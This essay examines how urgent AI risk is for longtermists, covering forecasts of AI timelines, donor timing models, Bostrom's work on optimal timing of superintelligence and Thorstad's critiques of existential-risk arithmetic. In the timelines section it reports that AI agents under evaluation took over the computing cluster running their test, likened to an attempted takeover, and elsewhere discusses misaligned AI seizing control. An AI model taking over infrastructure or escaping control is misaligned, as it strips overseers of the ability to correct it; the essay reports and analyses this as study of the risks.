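# How urgent is AI risk among longtermist priorities?

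## What does it mean to call a risk urgent rather than important?

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism adds that this priority usually outweighs all others. Longtermists focus particularly on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and many now rank advanced artificial intelligence as the greatest of these. Their usual argument relies on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a 1% chance of saving a thousand lives has an expected value of ten lives. If the future could hold vastly more people than the present, even a small reduction in the chance of losing that future has a very high expected value.

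Suppose a donor accepts all of this in December 2026 and has $100,000 to give. She can fund AI safety research this year, or she can invest the money, learn the field, and give a larger sum with better judgement in 2035. A student faces the same choice about time. He can join a safety team now or take a doctorate first. The expected value argument concerns how much there is to lose, so it doesn't settle when either of them should act.

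### Three claims that need different evidence

Arguments for working on AI risk often fail to distinguish three claims: that the stakes are large, that AI should get more of a donor's money than other problems, and that the money should be spent soon. The stakes depend on how bad one outcome would be. Priority depends on whether the next dollar does more good on AI than on pandemics or nuclear war. Urgency depends on whether a dollar spent on AI in 2026 does more good than the same dollar, plus whatever it has earned, spent on AI in 2035.

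How important a risk is doesn't determine how urgent it is. The brightening sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years, which puts everything at stake, but nobody needs to start working on it this decade. A donor may think AI is the most important problem in the world and still save her money until 2035, because she expects to know by then which research works. A moderately important problem can be very urgent if the only conference that could fix it meets next spring.

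For priority there is a standard test. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem receives, which matters because extra effort usually achieves more where little has been done. Tractability is how much of the problem a given increase in effort solves. Written out as scale, tractability and neglectedness in that order, the factors multiply and the units in the middle cancel:

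good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

That product doesn't account for timing, so a problem can score highest even if a donor is free to wait. But the factors change over time, and a field that is neglected in 2026 may be crowded by 2035. Urgency therefore depends on how the product will change, and in particular on whether tractability will drop to zero after some date.

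The case for treating AI risk as urgent rests largely on the possibility that people will permanently lose control of a powerful AI system, after which no amount of funding could prevent the loss. Such a deadline is more urgent for work that takes longer. A 2038 deadline, for example, leaves plenty of time for a six-month research project but little to spare for a treaty that needs ten years of negotiation.

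Longtermists who agree completely about the stakes can still disagree about when to act. Urgent longtermism is the view that longtermists should spend most of their effort soon, and patient longtermism is the view that they should mostly build up resources and knowledge for later.

### Forecasts of what?

The deadline depends on how soon AI becomes powerful enough to matter in this way. Forecasts of this are called timelines, and a careful timeline is a probability distribution over dates. A "short" timeline now usually means within about five years. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT, people with short timelines expected advanced AI in ten to twenty years, which is about what many people with long timelines expect today.

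Forecasters also have different events in mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Ord likens it to a cloud on a mountainside, which is easy to see from the valley but has no sharp edge for walkers climbing into it. He thinks that the mist has already begun, and that it is debatable whether we are in the cloud yet. He therefore forecasts transformative AI instead, meaning AI that changes civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress, or by being able to take over if it were misaligned (pursuing aims that people did not intend). He chose that threshold because plans that come to fruition after it are likely to be badly disrupted.

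A donor might want yet another date. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists several, including the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer in practice change how things turn out. That date bears most directly on her choice, but nearly all the forecasts below are about AI capabilities, so she has to guess how much time separates those capabilities from the point of no return.

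### How soon

AI in late 2026 is very capable but uneven. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that in November Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computing cluster that ran their evaluation. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, compares this episode to the course an attempted AI takeover would follow. AI is less advanced at physical work. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, to expect robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by next year.

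In March 2026, Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. Ord compared this with a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading voice for short timelines. Kokotajlo was forecasting AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then; his median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. That same month, a safety researcher gave the full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Ord says such ranges are wide because the evidence cannot pin down the date and well-informed people still disagree about it.

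Several of the shorter forecasts have since moved to earlier dates, and the largest single cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks going through Anthropic's internal data. It found that Anthropic's AI had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

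A doubling of overall progress implies a much bigger change in how fast the researchers work. Ajeya Cotra, who is at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates that change in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). AI capability grows with computing power for training and with better algorithms. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, so the whole acceleration must come from finding better algorithms, perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. That takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two count equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute, so labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra then allows for the easy ideas running out and arrives at about tenfold, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic staff informally report.

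The squaring depends on the equal weights. If labour counted for two thirds, the same speed-up would need only about 3 to 5 times as much labour. Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain, but uses it to argue that if the gains compound, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

Few forecasters go quite that far. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would prefer an all-AI research staff to the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress in the group, gave the superhuman researcher an even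 chance of arriving before 2029.

Earlier in the year, Patel would also have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Zvi (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, gives a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year if there is no slowdown.

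There are reasons to treat the new dates with caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders must take much on trust. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warn of possible modelling errors. The most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration this large by November. That miss is a good reason to revise the date, but also a reason to be less confident in the new one. Forecasts have also moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's median for AI that could do nearly all remote work was once 2027 and later moved back, while the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median for a related milestone, an automated coder, forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

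The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the most concrete case against short timelines. Many forecasts extrapolate a METR chart of the length of tasks AI can complete at a 50% or 80% success rate, where length is the time a person would need. Such a benchmark needs tasks that a machine can mark as passed or failed, which tend to be tidy. Naam compares the trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google on real work, which is messier, and finds that AI can complete only much shorter tasks. At the 80% success rate, the length of task AI could handle at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the chart's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied.

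Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

Naam's data undercut the METR finding less than they first appear to. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has not released figures of the same quality, while METR looked only at Anthropic. As Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's doubling applies to tasks that are easy to measure, which are the kind Naam distrusts. Test scores could be rising at twice the old rate while progress on messy work lags. Naam's data are therefore stronger evidence against the precise dates than against the acceleration. Naam's September argument that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up has held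 up less well.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) takes the view that AI is a "normal technology" to which people and institutions will adapt, unless and until there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He wrote this in July, before METR reported.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether such a loop would keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the METR findings as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, and as moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Erdil doubts the acceleration, which would require the feedback to continue for many orders of magnitude on a fixed stock of computing power. Erdil gives that a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more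 than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Even so, both told Patel that their probabilities are not hugely different and that the world needs a plan in either case.

The gap is large enough to matter to the donor. Suppose, crudely, that her money keeps its full value until the event happens and is worth nothing afterwards. Ord, who advises planning for the whole range of dates, gave transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance within five years and an even chance by 2038, so the chance that a gift in 2035 comes too late is between 20% and 50%. Waiting until then is worthwhile only if investment returns and better judgement together make each of today's dollars 1.25 to 2 times as effective. Kokotajlo's distribution in the Forethought essay, which is for a different event, put 63% before early 2033 and 76% before early 2037. On those numbers, each dollar would have to do about three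 or four times as much good, and Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier.

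## Does a vast future by itself give a reason to act now?

The donor compared 2026 with 2035 without considering how many people might live after her. That number affects her timing only if it makes acting now more valuable relative to acting later. Longtermists usually start with it, and it is so large that any delay can look reckless even when this condition isn't met.

### How many lives are at stake

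The best-known calculation is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Bostrom assumes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, with a billion people alive at any time. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth a hundred million (10⁸) lives in expectation.

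That figure holds even if no one leaves the Earth. If civilisation spreads to the stars and most minds run on computers, Bostrom's estimate rises to 10⁵² lives, and the same tiny reduction in risk is worth 10⁴⁴ of them. A number that large outweighs almost anything it is compared with, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that such figures don't account for how many later dangers humanity would have to survive to reach that future.

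Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue more carefully and don't need the largest figures. Their thesis covers the most important decisions people face today, such as how to spend money that could go to any cause. They claim that in those decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, which they take to begin about a century from now, and does much more good there than in the near future. Their benchmark for near-term good is malaria bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

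The effects of a donation might fade long before the far future begins, so Greaves and MacAskill look for what they call persistent states, conditions that the world would stay in for an extremely long time once it entered them. Extinction is one, and rule by a superintelligent system with fixed goals might be another. If the world could soon settle into either a good persistent state or a bad one, changing the odds between them has effects that last as long as the state does.

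Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10²⁴, but they also test their argument on 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper derives the lowest figure from only a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years with ten billion lives per century. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the coming century, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Multiplying these figures, $1 billion cuts the risk by one in 100,000, and $100 cuts it by one in a trillion.

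| Expected lives saved per $100 | If 10²⁴ future lives | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

If the future holds 10¹⁴ lives, pandemic preparedness and asteroid detection are both less cost-effective than bednets. Only AI safety still does better, by a factor of 4,000. Its estimate also has the weakest evidence, since Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work and rely on expert judgement instead. A factor of 4,000 leaves a lot of room for error, but someone who expects a modest future is relying heavily on two guesses about AI. The guesses also date from 2021, when the only major foundation focused on the problem spent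 under $30 million a year on it. Greaves and MacAskill call that neglect crucial to their argument.

None of this shows that the donor should give in 2026. Greaves and MacAskill count saving as a longtermist option. A society could set up a fund that pays out whenever a good enough chance to help the far future arises, whether during current citizens' lifetimes or later.

### What a delay costs

There is an older argument that every second of delay matters because the future could be vast. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, observes that stars are burning with nobody using their energy. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. Bostrom supposes that advanced technology could get 10⁴² computing operations per second from each star, and that running a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second. The supercluster could then support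 10³⁸ minds at a time. If each lives for a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10²⁹ potential lives. Even if everyone is biological, with ten billion people around each star, the loss is more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly, even though the argument so far looks like an overwhelming case for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years loses a tiny fraction of what they could support, while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. If the usable period is a billion years, each year of delay loses a billionth of the total. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is then worth a delay of ten million years, and Bostrom's own estimate is higher.

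The expansion of the universe causes another loss by carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calls the region that people could still influence the "affectable universe". Its radius is 16.5 billion light years, and it contains less than 5% of the galaxies we can currently observe. According to *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020), it shrinks by about one part in five billion a year, which is a tiny fraction even though it amounts to whole galaxies. A safety measure that delayed space settlement by ten years would make up for this loss if it raised humanity's chance of survival by one in 500 million.

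The 10²⁹ lives per second have dropped out of this comparison. Write V for the value of the whole future and p for the chance of surviving to enjoy it. A delay that loses a fraction d of the future, but raises the chance of survival by an amount s, is worthwhile when

(p + s) × (1 − d) × V > p × V

and V cancels. A bigger future makes the delay more costly and the extra safety more valuable in exactly the same proportion.

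Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* makes the same point with a curve showing how much value humanity produces at each moment. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future. Reducing existential risk protects a share of the entire area, so the benefit grows with the length of the future. Advancing progress by a year shifts the curve one year to the left. If an outside event, such as the death of the sun, fixes when humanity ends, people skip a year at today's level and gain one at the final level. That gain could be large, but a longer future doesn't by itself make it larger. If humanity instead ends through a technology it invents, faster progress may also bring the end forward by a year, in which case the only effect is to lose a year.

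In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord concludes that nobody knows enough about which case applies to be confident that faster progress is good. Even in the second case, faster progress could help by getting humanity through a dangerous period sooner. But then the benefit comes from lower risk, and a longtermist should compare it with other ways of lowering risk.

### Why the stakes cancel

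The same cancellation happens in the donor's choice of when to give. Let V now stand for the value of avoiding an AI catastrophe, and suppose that her gift today would cut the probability of one by a small amount c. Giving today is then worth c × V.

If she waits, investment growth and better judgement let a gift that arrives in time achieve g times as much. But the critical period, meaning the years in which people make the decisions that settle AI's long-run effects, may come first. Write q for the probability that it does, and assume as before that her money is then worth nothing. The two options are worth

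giving now: c × V

giving later: (1 − q) × g × c × V

Giving now is better when (1 − q) × g is less than 1. Both c and V cancel out, so the choice is the same whether V is eight billion lives or 10⁵².

If a donor waits five years with 5% growth a year, g is 1.05⁵, or about 1.28. If q, the chance that the critical period comes within those five years, is 0.2, then g(1 − q) is 1.02. Waiting is 2% better than acting now, which is about even given how rough the inputs are. If q is 0.5, the product is 0.64, and a donor who waits gives up more than a third of what she could have achieved. The two options break even when q is about 22%, or just under 5% in each year.

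From 2026 to 2035 the donor's money would grow by a factor of about 1.55, so the break-even chance is 36%. That is in the middle of the 20–50% range she got from Ord's timelines, so on his dates investment returns alone don't settle whether she should wait. On Kokotajlo's shorter timelines, the returns are far too small to justify waiting. But if five years of learning tripled what each dollar achieved, on top of the investment returns, g would be about 3.8 and she should wait even with q at 0.5.

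The size of the future still matters for what she funds, and it is a large part of the reason to choose AI safety over bednets. It also makes a mistake about timing more serious, whether she gives too early or too late. Giving too early wastes growth and knowledge that she could have used to protect that same future. So she has a strong reason to estimate q and g carefully, but no reason to round either of them in favour of giving sooner.

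The calculation depends on several assumptions, and the most important is that work done now helps as much if the critical period comes late as if it comes early. Suppose instead that today's work keeps only a fraction a of its effect in the late case. The value of giving now then falls from 1 to q + (1 − q) × a, in units of c × V. With q at 0.5 and a at zero, that is 0.5, which is less than the 0.64 from waiting, so waiting becomes the better choice. Giving now is better only if today's work keeps more than 28% of its effect.

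Some work would fail that test, such as a study of one 2026 model's quirks, which may be worth very little by 2040. But a researcher whose training she pays for in 2026 could be worth more in the late case than in the early one, because by then he or she will have trained others. A high chance of an early critical period is therefore a good reason to fund work that lasts, but a weaker one to fund work that will soon be obsolete.

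The calculation also assumes that the future is equally valuable whether the critical period comes early or late. If money would still do some good after the critical period, the formula understates the value of waiting. The donor also faces an all-or-nothing choice, whereas fuller models of spending over time let a funder pay out part of the money each year.

### Faster safety work is not faster AI

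People who call AI urgent sometimes mean that safety work should speed up and sometimes that AI development should. The inequality supports only speeding up safety work. Faster AI development raises q, which leaves less time for everyone planning to act later.

Some jobs both reduce risk and speed up AI progress. Suppose the student joins a safety team at an AI company, and his research also makes the company's models more useful, which brings the critical period forward by a month. At Ord's rate, settling space a month earlier saves about one part in 60 billion of the affectable universe. If losing a month of preparation raises the chance of catastrophe by just one in a million, the harm is 60,000 times as large as that benefit. The student should therefore judge the job by its overall effect on risk and give almost no weight to how much sooner the benefits arrive.

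A more serious longtermist case for speed is that well-aligned superintelligence might help people prevent wars and engineered pandemics, and each year without it leaves humanity exposed to those dangers. If they carry a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe a year, the loss from a year's delay is about five million times as large as the loss from receding galaxies. That is large enough to limit how long a longtermist should want to wait for safer AI.

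### If only existing people count

Bostrom's conclusion about speed depends on counting people who don't exist yet. He had already noted in the 2003 paper that someone who cares mainly about existing people would have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that those people die of old age before the benefits arrive. In February 2026 he returned to the question with detailed models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026). In that paper he takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people alive today.

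He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and the average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing and bring everyone's death rate down to that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Consider first a choice between launching now and never launching. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people longer expected lives when

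(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the medicine. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Never launching is an extreme alternative, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research continues. In his model, the danger of launching shrinks by a fixed percentage each year, but existing people die at a rate of 2.5% a year until the launch. If an immediate launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone and safety work cuts this risk by a tenth each year, the best delay is only about eight months, according to a table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If the risk starts at 5% instead, the best choice is to launch at once.

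The same model can serve longtermists with one change. Ordinary deaths don't end humanity's future, so the 2.5% death rate gives way to h, the yearly rate of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. If p is the initial risk from AI and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, humanity's chance of surviving a launch after t years is

e^(−ht) × (1 − p × e^(−rt))

and it is highest when t = ln(p × (r + h) ÷ h) ÷ r, or at t = 0 if that comes out negative. The first column of delays below is Bostrom's, and the other two follow from this formula. All of them assume that safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year.

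| Initial risk from AI | Best delay, existing people only | Best delay, long-run future, other risks 1% a year | Best delay, long-run future, other risks 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 16 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 8 years | 29 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 17 years | 38 years |

If AI risk starts at 20%, someone counting only existing people would launch while it was still almost 19%. A longtermist who put other dangers at 0.1% a year would wait until AI risk was below 1%. But if other dangers are as high as 1% a year and AI risk starts at only 5%, the longtermist would launch immediately too. Counting future people therefore lengthens the delay considerably if other risks are low, but it doesn't guarantee a long delay.

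The 29-year figure shouldn't be taken as a proposal, because the formula assumes that safety research keeps up the same pace for decades, that a successful launch ends every other existential risk, and that waiting does no harm itself. Bostrom doubts that safety progress would be so steady. He expects the fastest progress shortly after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system, so he roughly advises moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to pause briefly before deploying it fully ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He also notes that a pause could backfire by moving development to less scrupulous countries or by becoming a permanent ban. A permanent ban could itself count as an existential catastrophe if it deprived humanity of most of its potential.

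The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, strongly objects to Bostrom's 2026 paper. He finds it uncharacteristic of Bostrom to count only people alive today, and complains that the paper never mentions consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a gamble. Bostrom said that the paper implies no particular policy and that he was leaving the analysis that includes future generations for later work, though he added in an online version that it "might never get done".

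Häggström's best point applies even if only existing people count. Many of them care about future generations and would not accept a large chance of human extinction in exchange for a chance at a thousand-year life. Bostrom considers people's concern for their relatives and suggests it roughly balances out, since the young also want their parents and grandparents to live. But that covers only concern for people already alive. Counting existing people's preferences in full, not just their years of life, would probably support a longer delay.

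The disagreement over whose lives count matters much less for safety work. On Bostrom's assumptions, cutting the risk of extinction at launch by one percentage point adds about 14 years to the life expectancy of everyone alive at the time. The donor can therefore fund safety research without deciding whether future people count, but she would need to decide that before backing a long pause in AI development.

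## Is the present century unusual enough to justify acting now?

The size of the future does not affect the donor's choice between 2026 and 2035, but it is still much of her reason to prefer AI safety to bednets. There can be 10¹⁴ more lives only if humanity survives this century and a very large number of later ones. Someone who thinks this century is dangerous may expect later ones to be dangerous too. In that case, humanity probably has a short future, and the donor has little reason to hurry, because later centuries will need protection just as much as this one.

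### If the danger never ends

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, works out how constant danger affects the value of preventing extinction. He begins with a "Simple Model" that he takes from Ord, in which every century of human life has the same value v and carries the same risk of extinction r. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − r, two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

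v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v × (1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks as they are. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival secures this century's value, v, plus the value of everything after it, which together come to v ÷ r. The gain is

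(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

and the risk has cancelled out. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. When the risk is high, a cut of a tenth is more likely to save humanity, but humanity then has less time left to enjoy. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one century. On the podcast episode Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, recorded in October 2025, he compares this to curing an illness in someone's nineties, when another will soon follow, instead of in their thirties.

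Future centuries may be worth more than this one, because they may hold more people with better lives. Thorstad therefore also lets value grow, so that the Nth century is worth N times as much as the present one (linear growth) or N² times as much (quadratic growth). The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, as a multiple of the present century's value.

| Risk per century | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
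|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 5 | 495 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 50 | 49,950 |
| 0.02% | 0.1 | 500 | about 5 million |

Growth makes reducing risk more valuable at every level of risk, but far more so when the risk is low. With quadratic growth, someone who puts the risk at 0.2% should value the same proportional cut about 11,000 times as highly as someone who puts it at 20%. Making the protection last longer changes little. If the risk is 20% per century and people somehow cut it by a tenth in every future century, the benefit is still worth only five-ninths of a century.

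Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk could still be a very good use of money, and AI safety can do well even on the Simple Model. Suppose AI accounts for half of a 20% risk this century and that $1 billion prevents 1% of AI catastrophes, as Greaves and MacAskill assume. Total risk then falls from 20% to 19.9%, a relative reduction of 0.5%. If a century contains ten billion lives, this is worth 50 million lives, or $20 per life, compared with $4,000 per life for bednets. But the advantage over bednets is now only a factor of 200, and it depends heavily on the 1% guess. If $1 billion prevents fewer than 0.005% of AI catastrophes, bednets do more good.

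### What published estimates leave out

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to well-known calculations. Bostrom's figure for the value of cutting risk by a millionth of a percentage point depends on humanity lasting another billion years, or ten million centuries. Humanity has even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long only if the risk per century is below two in a million. That is about 100,000 times lower than the 15–20% that many longtermists estimate for this century. Bostrom's calculation therefore greatly overstates the benefit unless the catastrophe prevented is the last serious one humanity faces.

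The estimated cost-effectiveness of reducing a risk can depend heavily on the level of other risks and how long the reduction lasts. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that cuts the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%, in a world where ten billion people would otherwise live on for a million years. In their most favourable estimate, the programme cost 12.5 cents per year of life saved. When Thorstad adds a 20% risk per century from all causes, the cost rises to $50, because other disasters would cut short many of the futures it saved. If the programme also lowers the risk for only one century instead of all 10,000, the cost rises to $250. By comparison, the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

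Each future century is also worth less if fewer people live in it. Bostrom treated a steady population of one billion as a conservative assumption, but Thorstad replies that standard demographic models give a significant chance of far fewer people than that. Digital minds could make future centuries worth more if they become numerous and their lives count morally.

### If the danger soon ends

Longtermists who think the present risk is high can avoid Thorstad's result if they also think that risk will soon fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has the technology to destroy itself and either learns to control it or dies out. The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period.

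Suppose that the perils last N centuries, with a risk of r in each, and that the risk then drops permanently to a lower level s. Once humanity reaches safety, its future is worth S = v × (1 − s) ÷ s. Thorstad shows that cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the perilous centuries, which is always less than one century's value. The part after it is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety, which can be very large.

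Take v = 1, r = 0.2, f = 0.1 and s = 0.0001. A safe future is then worth 9,999 centuries. If the perils last only one century, the reduction is worth

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 9,999 = 200 centuries

If they last twenty centuries, humanity has only a 1.4% chance of surviving the other nineteen, and the same reduction is worth about 3 centuries. The next table gives the value in centuries for other lengths and other levels of later risk. The single-century row comes from the formula, and Thorstad calculated the others.

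| Length of the perils | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares a weekend in which someone has a 20% chance of dying each day with a whole year of such days. It makes sense to work hard to survive the weekend. But someone facing the year will probably die whatever they do, so they might as well enjoy the time they have.

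If the time of perils is short, greater danger is also a reason to do more. When N is 1, the formula simplifies to f × v × r ÷ s, so doubling this century's risk doubles the value of cutting it by a given fraction. Most people would have expected this before seeing the Simple Model.

How long the time of perils lasts also affects when to act. If it lasts one century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 200 centuries, while cutting the next century's risk by a tenth is worth only 0.08 centuries. But if it lasts twenty centuries, humanity has to survive all twenty to reach safety. Cutting the risk by a tenth in the last of them then improves the odds of survival exactly as much as cutting it by a tenth now, and a donor could invest her money in the meantime. The case for urgent AI work therefore depends on the risk being high now and falling soon.

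The donor doesn't have to be sure that the perilous period will be short. Suppose she gives a 10% chance that it lasts one century and a 90% chance that it lasts twenty. The short period contributes 0.1 × 200 = 20 centuries to the expected value of reducing risk now, and the long one contributes 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Almost 90% of the value is in the case she thinks unlikely, so she should plan mainly for that case. The value of the future cancelled out of her earlier calculation because it was the same on both sides, but it doesn't cancel here because humanity has far more to gain if the period is short.

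### What could end it

A fall in risk from 20% to 0.01% per century is a 2,000-fold drop, and Thorstad doubts that the usual explanations can account for it. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, and Thorstad considers political unity as one form this could take. Several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a united humanity would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as one of those countries. That might make preventing extinction twenty times as important to those in charge, which is a big improvement but far too small to explain a 2,000-fold drop.

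Other people expect settling space to make humanity safe. Colonies would protect humanity from asteroids, but Ord estimated the total existential risk from natural causes at about one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six from all causes. A colony on Mars probably couldn't stop a superintelligent AI that had already taken over the Earth.

Thorstad has more respect for an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. A society that allocates its resources well will then move workers and research into safety, and existential risk will eventually fall towards zero. Thorstad objects that risk in this model comes from consumption, whereas AI and engineered pandemics become dangerous through advances in technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that deflects asteroids away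 from Earth could also deflect one towards it. And real societies don't allocate resources this well, because each country would prefer others to pay for safety.

*High risk, low reward* leaves aside the explanation that matters most for AI: AGI itself could end the perils, for example by providing strong protection. In a comment quoted in EA Forum's *Time of perils*, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that the risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Cheap detection and sterilisation could make people immune to biological threats, and aligned AI could block misaligned AI. AI police systems could enforce a ban on wars with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

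AGI could also end the period of danger by giving someone, or some system, lasting control over the future. If the first superintelligence gains decisive power, its goals or those of its controllers might never change, leaving little for anyone else to decide. The period of danger would then end even if those goals were terrible, but that outcome would be an existential catastrophe.

For the stakes to be astronomical, humanity must survive the arrival of AGI, and AGI must then nearly eliminate the danger from pandemics, war and whatever people invent later. Ord's estimate of one in six includes a one in ten risk from misaligned AI. If only that risk disappears, humanity still faces a risk of about one in 15 per century. By the formula, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth only a quarter of a century.

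Thorstad explained his doubts on Into AI Safety. The longtermist argument needs the risk to fall by four or five orders of magnitude and stay there for about a billion years, and he finds it suspiciously convenient that longtermists believe exactly that. He also thinks AI could only have such powers after a "singularity", in which it rapidly improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, an EA Forum post about his work on that idea, he accepts that progress might speed up after a breakthrough such as a digital copy of a human brain, but sees no reason to expect the faster progress to last long enough for a singularity.

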